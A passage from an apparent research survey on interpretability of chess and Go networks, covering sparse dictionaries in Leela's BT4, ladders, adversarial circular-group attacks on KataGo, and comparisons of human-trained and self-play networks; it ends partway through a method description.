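This is some of the best evidence that a human chess concept corresponds to something that affects Leela's moves. However, the researchers found the direction through its effect on move choice, not by looking for an encoding of threats. The experiment shows that pushing the network toward less cautious moves recovers many sacrifices, but not that the network's caution depends on anything like Stockfish's concept of a threat. Several other concepts also improved the results, though less than those most directly about safety.

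The training target would have favoured the sacrifice if the forgotten puzzles had come up in training. When the researchers ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. This is evidence against the possibility that the network was doing what it was trained to do.

These findings limit what we can infer from look-ahead but don't contradict Jenner and colleagues, who claimed only that look-ahead matters in certain positions that Leela solves. Look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on the move. The influences that override it are useful overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2,268 and the version that stopped one layer earlier only 1,670.

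### A sparse dictionary for a whole network

In all of these tests, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead used a fitting procedure to find the features. They studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network that also has 15 layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between squares, and an MLP module, a small network that processes each square separately. They fitted a sparse dictionary to each module.

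For an MLP, the dictionary is a transcoder, which imitates the module's computation using few features at a time:

z = TopK(W₁x + b₁),  ŷ = W₂z + b₂.

Here x is the module's input at one square, and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction of the module's output there. Each row of W₁ is a pattern that one feature detects, and each column of W₂ is what that feature contributes to the output. Each module's transcoder has 16,384 features, but TopK keeps only the 30 largest activations at each square and sets the rest to zero. For attention modules, Lin and colleagues used a similar dictionary called Lorsa, whose features also show which squares their information came from. The dictionaries reproduce more than 60% of the variance in every module's output but still miss a non-negligible share.

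Three chess players, with ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored the features from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind each was. They scored consistency, meaning how well the squares that activate a feature fit a single idea, at an average of 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for Lorsa features and 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. They found the features fairly simple, with average complexity scores of 2.25 for transcoders and 2.54 for Lorsa.

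Lin and colleagues then wrote a rule for each of a selection of features and checked it automatically. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. Suppose 1,000 squares satisfy a rule, and a feature is active on 125 squares, including 100 of those 1,000. Its precision is 80% and its recall 10%. These are some of the results, with layers numbered from 0:

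| Proposed meaning of the feature | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square that a bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Exchange of queens | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Own rook or queen lost because of a check | 3 | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Enemy queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
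| Square of the same colour as the king's | 7 | 100% | 8.6% |

The perfect score for the opponent's knight is weak evidence of learning, since the input already marks every knight. The more interesting tactical features have lower precision and often very low recall.

A feature with 10% recall is inactive in nine out of ten cases of the concept it is supposed to represent. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall partly to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. If so, the network might represent mate threats by the queen with several features, each covering some kinds of threat. Or it might have several unrelated patterns that only people group together as mate threats. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would have to find the other features, check that together they cover most mate threats, and test whether later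 layers process them in the same way.

High precision alone therefore supports only the weaker claim that the feature is active in some instances of the human concept. For example, every square where the square-colour feature is active has the same colour as the king's square, but the feature is inactive on over 90% of squares of that colour. Its activity must also depend on something besides colour, which the human label leaves out.

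### A missed checkmate

Researchers learn more from the features by altering them. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7+). BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one Lichess puzzles, but here it gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a different queen capture.

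The checkmate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting this link in all three reduced the probability of the checkmate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Steering the features with α = −2 reduced it to 0.7%, but this does more than remove them and may produce activations unlike those of any real position.

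The checkmate also depends on a black knight on g7, which blocks Black's rook from defending h7. One feature marks the squares that the rook covers, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. In both experiments, the change was in the direction expected from the feature's meaning. So at least in this position, BT4 uses the ideas that a bishop supports an attack and that a rook defends a square.

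Lin and colleagues attribute the missed checkmate to White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. Deleting the pawn from the board raised the network's probability for the checkmate to 91.7%, and removing the feature that detects a pawn on g2 raised it to 90.6%. According to the researchers, the pawn makes White's queen and king seem well defended, and the network overvalues this defence and favours a cautious continuation.

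The experiments clearly trace the missed checkmate to the pawn on g2, but only tentatively to overvalued defence. Removing the pawn feature is much like hiding the pawn, so it unsurprisingly has the same effect as deleting the pawn. The researchers also tested features closer to the supposed overvaluation of defence. Steering against a queen-exchange feature, which tends to be more active when the queen has protection, raised the probability of the checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 63 for removing the pawn. Making g7 appear open to a rook attack lowered the probability of the pawn capture there from 35.8% to 32.6%.

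Lin and colleagues also traced BT4's choice in the position with the knight sacrifice on g6. Features for a rook attack were active at h4 two moves before the rook could reach it. A different method on a different network thus supports the finding of look-ahead.

But BT4 computes different lines of play side by side, through mostly different features, while a human player usually calculates one line and then another. For the two most likely moves in each position, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influenced each one. On average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both.

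### Whether dictionaries impose their own units

A procedure that must fit activations with 30 features at a time will always return some features, and these may reflect the procedure more than the network. Research on language models gives reason to take this objection seriously.

If a dictionary recovered the network's own units, fitting it again from a different random start should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared between such runs on one language model. A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary that reconstructs activations, whereas a transcoder predicts a module's output from its input. TopK dictionaries, the type used for BT4, varied more between runs than an older type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations,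 not a list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They fitted 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, to the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature from one dictionary had a close match in about 75% of the others. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also lay in roughly the same region of the activations in every run, which suggests that the dictionaries find the same structure there but divide it differently.

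Besides reappearing, a dictionary should outperform random baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary dictionaries with baselines whose features were tied to random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary dictionaries scored 0.90. On causal editing, which tests whether altering features changes one fact in the model's output without changing others, the baselines scored 0.73 and the ordinary dictionaries 0.72. Successful interventions are therefore not enough to show that a dictionary has found the network's own units.

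However, the most successful baseline was only partly random. Its directions could move away from their random starting points as long as the cosine similarity stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction, so these dictionaries had considerable room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for causal editing fell to about 0.6. They did not test transcoders. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries rather than a rejection of the method.

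For BT4, the interventions are therefore better evidence than the human ratings, but neither shows that the features are the units the network itself uses. Lin and colleagues compared their features with single neurons, which are easier to beat than a partly random dictionary. They also used a rule to choose which features to check from nearly half a million, and a collection that large will contain some that match human ideas by chance. The patching experiments on look-ahead avoid this problem because their units are the squares of the board, which the network's design keeps separate.

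The choice of positions also affects which features a dictionary finds. Lin and colleagues fitted theirs to activations from 800 million squares sampled from human games on Lichess. Fitting a dictionary does not change the network, so these games can't have put human concepts into BT4. But when Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK dictionaries on artificial data with known features that varied widely in frequency, the dictionaries recovered only 43% of the features, mostly the most common ones. A dictionary fitted to human games will probably favour features common in human play and miss those that matter mainly in positions people rarely reach. Fitting a second dictionary to Leela's self-play games and comparing the two would show how large this effect is.

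## Human concepts that strong self-play systems lack

A system lacks a human concept if human players apply the concept generally and the system has either no version of it or only an approximation that fails on unusual positions. A low linear probe score, like those for many pawn concepts in AlphaZero, doesn't show that a concept is missing, because the probe can miss a concept that the system encodes. Better evidence is that the system misplays positions that anyone with the concept would play correctly.

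Even a repeated failure can have causes other than a missing concept. Leela Chess Zero missed a checkmate it normally finds because something else outweighed it. A program may also apply a concept correctly nearly every time and still lose through a single mistake. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* contains a possible example, a constructed Go position that Black can always win by connecting two of its groups as soon as White plays between them, as with a bridge in Hex. KataGo, playing both sides, lost as Black 40% of the time. If Black had to answer 17 such moves and one mistake lost the game, a program that answered each move correctly 97% of the time would also lose about 40% of its games.

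### Ladders

In a ladder, a threatened group keeps extending to two liberties and the attacker keeps reducing it to one. Each extension turns a corner, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, the next extension doesn't gain a second liberty and the attacker captures the whole group. If it reaches one of the defender's own stones, called a ladder breaker, the group escapes and the attacker is left badly overextended.

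The ladder is often the first tactic a Go beginner learns. Each side has only one sensible move at every step, so a player can trace the ladder's diagonal path by eye and check for a stone that would let the defender escape.

Ladders are hard for a neural network because the result can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. Reading one can take about 60 moves, as xela notes in *How LZ reads out ladders*. Either the network judges the result without search, or the search has to follow the ladder to its end. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in training. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, yet it often mishandled ladders, according to Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*. KataGo can't show whether self-play learns ladders unaided, because David Wu gave its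 network ladder information computed by ordinary code.

Leela Zero has no such input. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, researchers tested its network without search on 50 pairs of boards, one with a ladder breaker and one without. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. They then ran the network on the boards without a breaker while copying in activations from the boards with one. Copying one of the network's 256 channels in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the change on a logarithmic scale, enough to lower the probability to about 6%. So Leela Zero encodes whether a simple ladder works and uses that information.

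The network's version of the concept is less general than a human player's, though. It has separate mechanisms for ladders in each of the four diagonal directions, whereas a person learns one idea and applies it in every direction. Information also travels at most two points per block, so a ladder breaker 18 points away can't affect the network's evaluation of the ladder until about the ninth block.

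In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested ladders on a much larger scale. They collected 1,655,000 ladders from human games, half escapes and half captures, and trained a small extra output on a frozen network to predict the result. The output was right for 59.15% of test ladders with a convolutional network like AlphaZero's, and for 80.01% with a network that also had transformer blocks, which can pass information directly between any two points. Undecided answers counted as wrong, so guessing would not necessarily score 50%. Both networks had learned from strong human players' games, so self-play can't be the only reason networks have difficulty with ladders.

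### Circular groups

To judge whether a group is alive, a Go player first looks for eyes, the empty spaces it encloses. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, because an enemy stone played in one eye would have no liberties and capture nothing while the group still had a liberty in the other. A group without two eyes usually has to connect to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it. Capturing them often becomes a race, and the player counts both sides' liberties to see who wins.

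A circular group loops around and connects to itself, usually with enemy stones inside the loop. It lives or dies by the same rules as any other group. Such groups are rare in normal play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The training took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo's. The program learned to lure KataGo into forming a circular group and then capture it. It used 600 simulations per move and won

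- all 1,000 games against KataGo without search,
- 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move,
- 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million, and
- 72% of 50 games against KataGo with ten million.

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacking program is otherwise a poor player, ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level, on a public Go server.

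One game shows how the attack works. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began to build a small group that looked dead. From move 74, the attacker used that group to start an encirclement, and over the next hundred or so moves KataGo's stones formed a loop around the group. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

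People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the research team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Others have repeated the attack by hand against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other programs.

To check that the loop itself causes the misjudgement, the researchers made pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, with the loop complete in one and broken in the other. The change does not affect which groups are alive, how many liberties they have or what the best move is, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

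### Attempted repairs

KataGo's developers began to train against the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with circular groups. These included contrasting positions in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or eyes. The original attacker then won only 118 of 2,000 games against the new network when that network played without search. But after further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of games against one that used 4,096 simulations per move.

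Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. In one, KataGo trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against KataGo, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play. The table shows how often each system lost to attackers that were trained against it and won by using circular groups.

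| System under attack | Its simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

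Each version of KataGo faced a different attacker, so the rising figures from 2023 to 2024 don't mean that KataGo got worse. After the nine rounds, it could beat every earlier attacker but not the newest. The new attacks varied the size and position of the loop and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues think a human would find these differences subtle and the new attacks no harder to defend against.

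The repairs did make attacks harder. One attacker, which had not started from the circular strategy, beat the nine-round KataGo in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but in only 4% at 4,096.

Ju and colleagues also tested their mixed network on 24 openings that already contained a circular group. The original attacker beat their convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed network in 23.91%. This is a real improvement, but they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's first repair also looked successful until someone trained a new attacker against it.

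### Does KataGo lack the concept?

The argument from these defeats to a missing concept has four premises.

1. A player with a general concept of a living group applies it to circular groups as well as ordinary ones.
2. Such a player would save the group in the positions where KataGo loses it.
3. KataGo repeatedly fails to save it, even with a very large search.
4. Nothing other than a missing concept explains the failure.

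The second premise is well supported. Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur can defend correctly virtually 100% of the time by capturing the stones inside the loop first. The win rates establish the third premise.

The fourth is harder to establish, but the main alternative explanations fit the evidence poorly. If KataGo detected the danger but gave it too little weight when choosing a move, its estimated chance of winning should still fall. Instead, it continues to predict a win with high probability. The misjudgement also lasts for much of the game and appears in isolated positions, so it is not a single slip in a long sequence.

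Whether KataGo has the concept of life and death depends on how strictly "concept" is defined. It judges ordinary groups well enough to beat professionals, so it has some concept of life and death. This approximation matches the human concept on ordinary groups but fails on groups that form loops. By the definition above, KataGo lacks the general concept.

People handle the particular concept at issue better than KataGo does, though this doesn't show that human concepts are robust in general. People have blind spots too, and training an attacker over millions of games against a frozen copy of a grandmaster, which nobody has done, might expose some of them. Tseng and colleagues make the comparison precise with a standard they call human robustness. A system fails it if an ordinarily skilled person could take over at some point and, without hindsight, consistently and intentionally get a substantially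 better result. The person doesn't have to choose when to take over, so they don't need to foresee the system's mistakes. KataGo fails this standard even when the person is an amateur.

Self-play rarely visits such positions, which probably explains much of the failure. But this doesn't show that KataGo has the concept, because a general concept should help in positions a player hasn't seen before. Training on added examples taught KataGo to handle particular kinds of loop, but it kept failing on others, which suggests that a lack of examples wasn't the only problem. A much larger and more varied set might still work, a possibility Tseng and colleagues leave open. Rarity is a weaker explanation for failures with ladders, which come up often in ordinary games.

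Shih and colleagues found that the network in a program that solves life-and-death problems misjudged some rare patterns. In one problem, it misjudged the position for the first two moves of a winning line. In another, where the player lets the opponent capture stones in order to capture back, it preferred a slower route to the solution. The program's search still solved both problems. This is weak evidence about superhuman play, because the network is small, its training rewarded living quickly, and an amateur player chose the seven problems because they were interesting.

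### Evidence from inside the networks

KataGo's activations suggest that its network responds to loops but makes the wrong inference from them. This differs slightly from Tseng and colleagues' statement that Go programs fail to represent circular shapes. When the researchers compared activations on complete and broken loops, two or three channels in layer 26 differed across the whole board. The same channels changed after KataGo trained on circular positions, and they showed no unusual difference between two positions in which the loop was already broken. However, the researchers did not alter these channels, and they caution that the error may originate in earlier layers.

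David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the error might arise from how information about a group passes from point to point through the network. In a loop, the information can return to where it started and be treated as new, so the network would count the same liberties more than once. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu argues that the double counting is more likely to involve eyes. A group with two or more eyes is almost always alive in the training data, whatever surrounds it, so counting part of an eye twice would make a doomed group look completely safe. This would explain KataGo's confidence. It would also explain how the rarity of loops could leave the concept missing, since a faulty way of counting gives the right answer for ordinary groups and training does little to correct it.

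The transformer's defeats show that the error doesn't require a convolutional design, which led Tseng and colleagues to suspect self-play. But the convolutional network that lost 70.44% of its games to the original attacker had learned from human games, so the error can also occur without self-play.

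## Networks trained on human games compared with self-play networks

Results from AlphaZero show that a network can learn human concepts without human games, but they don't show whether training on human games would have made its concepts more human. Suppose a probe for king safety scores 0.6 on AlphaZero. If the same probe scored 0.9 on a network trained on grandmasters' games, part of the concept would seem to come from human play. If it scored 0.6 on both networks, the low score would have more to do with the labels, the probe or the way networks learn chess than with the lack of human games.

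### A clean comparison

A clean comparison would use two networks with the same architecture, size, inputs and kind of training target, one trained on human games and the other on the same number of self-play games. Researchers would fit the same probes to both, using equal numbers of positions from human games and self-play, because human positions alone could favour the network that trained on them. They would also train each network several times to measure how much the results vary between runs. If the probe score for king safety varies by 0.05 between self-play runs, a gap of 0.04 between a self-play network and a human-trained one could be due to that variation.

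Playing strength is harder to hold fixed, because people play worse than strong programs and a network that imitates them usually ends up weaker too. Training a third network on games from an early self-play version, about as strong as the human players, could help separate the effect of strength from that of human data. If its concepts resembled those of the human-trained network, weaker play would probably explain why that network's concepts differ from those of the strong self-play network. If they resembled those of the strong self-play network, human data would be the better explanation.

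No published study appears to have done all this, though some pairs of networks come close. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) describes two policy networks in the original AlphaGo that had identical structures. One learned from 28.4 million human positions and moves. The other started from the first one's parameters and then learned from self-play, so it also depended on human data. The two Go networks that Tomlin and colleagues probed were trained independently, but they differed in their inputs and strength.

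Maia is a family of chess networks that predict human moves. According to *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024), Maia has the same architecture as Leela Chess Zero but trains on human games, with a separate network for each range of player ratings. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Maia's best networks predicted over 52% of the moves that people played. Its lowest score was 46%, for a network trained on players rated 1900 and tested on players rated 1100. No version of Leela or Stockfish scored above 46% at any level. Training on human games therefore makes a network's moves more human, but this doesn't show that its internal representations differ, because two networks could encode the same pins and threats and still choose different moves.

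### One design for Maia-3 and Leela

A newer pair of networks shares a more modern design, the transformer described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). Like the Leela network in the look-ahead experiments, it keeps separate activations for each square. A new component adjusts how much information passes between squares according to the position, so that this flow can reflect how pieces move.

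Maia-3, which predicts human moves, and Leela-CF, which runs inside Leela Chess Zero, both use this design. Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of the moves in a test set of 884,049 positions, compared with 55.9% for the best earlier system. Leela was more than 100 Elo points stronger with Leela-CF than with an older convolutional network of similar size, and versions of Leela with this design won several tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

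Leela-CF did not generate its own training games. It learned from games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, so its data were still free of human moves. The two networks differ in several other ways:

| | Maia-3 | Leela-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | Human blitz games on Lichess | Leela's self-play games |
| Move target | The move the person played | The search's distribution over moves |
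| Parameters | 79 million | 191 million |
| Layers | 8 | 15 |
| Inputs besides the pieces | Both players' ratings | Castling rights, repetitions, side to move, a move counter |

Monroe and colleagues found in early experiments that Leela-CF's additional inputs did not noticeably change its performance, so that difference may matter little. The move target could matter more, because a person's move is a single choice and sometimes a mistake, whereas the search's distribution also shows which other moves were nearly as good.

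Monroe and colleagues looked for concepts by fitting a sparse dictionary to two middle layers of an earlier version of Maia-3. The dictionary has 8,192 features, many of which match familiar tactics such as forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins. The researchers also described the first 20 features from each layer, which are a fairer sample than a hand-picked selection because the order of the features is arbitrary. One of these is active on an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, and another on an enemy king in danger of checkmate on its back rank.

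Other features match patterns that players would recognise but rarely name, such as an empty square next to a rook in the corner. One feature responds either to a rook in the corner or to a square where a central pawn could go, which is hard to see as a single concept. The researchers found no meaning for at least six of the 40 features and only a partial meaning for one more.

We should expect to find human concepts in a network trained on human games. Fitting the same dictionary to Leela-CF would be informative, but Monroe and colleagues did not do this. For Leela-CF, they show only maps of how information passes between squares. In one attention head, the map covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves later.

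The features of Maia-3 can't be compared directly with those that Lin and colleagues found in another Leela network, BT4, because the dictionaries, layers and ways of naming features all differ. If one list contains more recognisable tactics, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Stockfish's network and a network trained on Stockfish

According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Stockfish used a hand-written evaluation function from its first release in 2008 until version 12 in 2020, which made a neural network its main method. Later versions kept both methods for a time, so *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) could compare human-written knowledge with learned knowledge in the same engine.

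They fitted probes to the network and also approximated each evaluation by a weighted sum of human concepts, much as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero. They measured a concept's importance by its Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the evaluation over all combinations of the other concepts. They found that the network can detect some threats without searching ahead. AlphaZero's network seemed to do something similar when it took an imminent queen capture into account.

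In later work, Pálsson and Björnsson tested several kinds of probe on a world-class chess engine, because other researchers had questioned how reliable probing is. Pálsson reports in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), that a concept's probe score is only moderately correlated with its importance to the evaluation. So even if king safety were easier to decode from a human-trained network than from a self-play one, the human-trained network would not necessarily rely on it more.

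In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov and colleagues probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. It learned by imitating Stockfish's evaluations rather than through self-play.

They tested for six strategic concepts, using positions from a collection of 1,500 that experts had labelled. They also had strong players label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. The rules of movement stay the same, but memorised openings become useless. The most accurate of their three methods looks for a sparse list of weights that gives positions with a concept a higher score than positions without it. These are its accuracies when the researchers fitted the weights on standard chess:

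| Concept | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts (advanced knights that a pawn protects) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. In their abstract they report a 10–20% drop in accuracy, but the drops in their table are only 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three methods. They also have just 40 Chess960 positions for each concept. If a test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, the margin of error at 75% accuracy would be about nine points. The drop for any single concept is therefore uncertain, but the fact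 that accuracy fell for all six is harder to dismiss.

The concepts were also harder to decode in layers closer to the output. The researchers probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers. Probe accuracy was mostly 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 but only 50–65% by layer 15, where chance is 50%. The researchers describe this as a drift toward "alien" representations.

The decline may also have a more ordinary explanation. The network reads the board as a string of characters followed by a candidate move, and two of the three probes use only the activations at the move. In late layers, those activations may keep only what is needed to judge the move, while activations for the rest of the string still carry information about outposts and open files. The third probe uses the whole string, and its accuracy also declines, but it was weak to begin with, at 57–67% on standard chess. Lomasov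 and colleagues report no scores for the raw input or an untrained network, so some of the early accuracy may come from the board itself.

The decline differs from what McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero, where some concepts faded but many remained decodable up to the last block. This difference doesn't show that learning from an engine produces less human concepts than self-play does, because the two studies used different architectures, concepts and probes, and AlphaZero has no separate place in its input for a candidate move. No one fitted the same probes to a copy of this transformer trained on human moves. Concepts might fade in that copy too, since its late layers would also have to produce a move.

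### Imitating players who miss a threat

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network that learns to play like people who overlook threats also loses track of those threats. It used Maia-2, a single network that predicts moves for players at 11 rating levels. Because the rating is an input, the researchers could change it while keeping the position and the network's parameters fixed.

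One study of Maia-2 collected 1.15 million positions in which the model predicts a serious mistake at the lowest player rating and the best move at higher ones. The study also defined 172 yes-or-no concepts, of which 128 are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Another 40, covering forks, pins and positional structure, follow McGrath and colleagues. In 93.6% of the positions, the move predicted for a strong player deals with at least one of these concepts that the move predicted for a weak player does not.

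The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the rating levels. Probes fitted at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. Maia-2 therefore encodes threats that it predicts a weak player will ignore.

To test whether this information could support better moves, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into move scores, separately for each of 71 concepts. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they retrained the layer using only activations from the highest rating, the share at low ratings still reached 80.0%. Because the final layer is linear and the rest of the network did not change, the activations must already have contained the information needed for these moves in a form that a linear layer could use.

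However, each retrained layer mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts. The experiment shows that the network has enough information to respond to a particular threat, but not that a network imitating a weak player has the ability to play well overall.

Amplifying features associated with a concept, without retraining, also raised the share of best moves at low ratings to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. The probe scores changed by less than one point on average. This suggests that a lower rating changes how Maia-2 uses its concepts but does not remove them.

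The stable probe scores are less surprising given how Maia-2 works. A convolutional network first processes the board, and the rating enters only in the two transformer blocks that follow. The convolutional network may already do much of the threat detection. Maia-2 also uses the same parameters to predict strong players' moves, so its training rewards learning concepts that weak players miss. One of the original Maia networks, trained only on players rated around 1100, would be a harder test. The concepts are simple facts about the current board, and Jiao and colleagues leave long-term plans to future work.

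Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, asked where a network computes its moves rather than what probes can decode. He used a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and raised its rating input from 700 to 2500. At each rating, he removed the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads' effects:

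D = Σ ℓ · m(ℓ) / Σ m(ℓ),

where m(ℓ) is the total size of the changes from removing heads in layer ℓ. If layers 2 and 6 each contribute 1, D is 4. If layer 6's contribution grows to 3, D rises to 5.

For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, D rose by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings. For similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it rose by 0.52 to 0.55. D also rose by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for the network's most likely blunders, even though they became less likely at higher ratings. Growing confidence in good moves therefore does not fully explain the change.

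One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two deeper heads became four to eight times as influential on knight forks as the rating rose, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. One of these two seems to link valuable pieces to the squares from which a knight could attack them. Litman did not fit probes, so he does not show whether forks can still be decoded at low ratings. But both studies suggest that a network can play worse by relying less on what it computes, without losing the ability to compute it.

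His result also complicates comparisons between separately trained networks. If the skill setting alone changes the depth at which one network carries out its computation, a human-trained network and a stronger self-play network may differ at layer 5 just because one is stronger. Researchers would need to compare all the layers, or each concept's best layer.

### What human data can explain

Maia and Leela have the same architecture, so it is reasonable to attribute their different moves to their training. But besides human ideas, Maia's training reflects the players' mistakes, their lower strength and the goal of predicting a person's choice. To isolate the effect of human ideas, researchers would have to compare Maia with a network that imitates equally weak players who never saw a human game.

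Researchers have found human concepts in both networks trained on human games and self-play networks, but they have not yet measured a difference between the two, because they have not tested a matched pair with the same probes. It is therefore unknown whether human data would have given AlphaZero more of these concepts, made them easier to decode, or changed how much the network uses them.

Monroe and colleagues have released their code and data, so researchers could train two Chessformers of the same size, one on human games and one on self-play games, with the same inputs and targets. If probes for forks and king safety scored higher on the human-trained network only for positions from human games, the likely cause would be its familiarity with those positions. If the gap also appeared on self-play positions, and persisted when the human-trained network was compared with an equally weak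 network trained without human data, that would be good evidence that human games make a network's concepts more human.

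## Finding concepts that humans do not have

Schut and colleagues call a concept machine-unique if the network encodes it but human experts do not have it. Their example of machine-unique knowledge is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. They list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They set the first aside and call the other two "superhuman knowledge". So the knowledge they count as machine-unique may consist of familiar ideas that AlphaZero uses in an unfamiliar way.

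A linear probe cannot find a concept that humans don't have, because humans cannot label the positions needed to train it. Low probe scores for human concepts, like those for the deeper layers in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, don't show what a network encodes instead. The factorisation that McGrath and colleagues used needs no labels, but it cannot distinguish a new concept from a combination of known ones. A search for machine-unique concepts therefore needs a way to generate candidates without labels, and then tests of whether each candidate is useful and new.

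### From a disagreement to a vector

Schut and colleagues start with two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. They go through AlphaZero's games and keep the positions where the two versions prefer different moves. AlphaZero learned whatever makes the difference in these positions late in training. Late learning is only a rough guide to novelty, however, because AlphaGo Zero also mastered ladders late, and human Go players already knew about those.

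For each position they kept, the method has four steps.

1. Run the tree search and record the line of play that AlphaZero prefers.
2. Take inferior lines from the same search tree, as judged by their estimated value or number of visits. Some leave the preferred line at the first move and others a move or two later. Discard any that AlphaZero rates about as highly as the preferred line, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.
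3. Record the network's activations at one layer for every position in every line.
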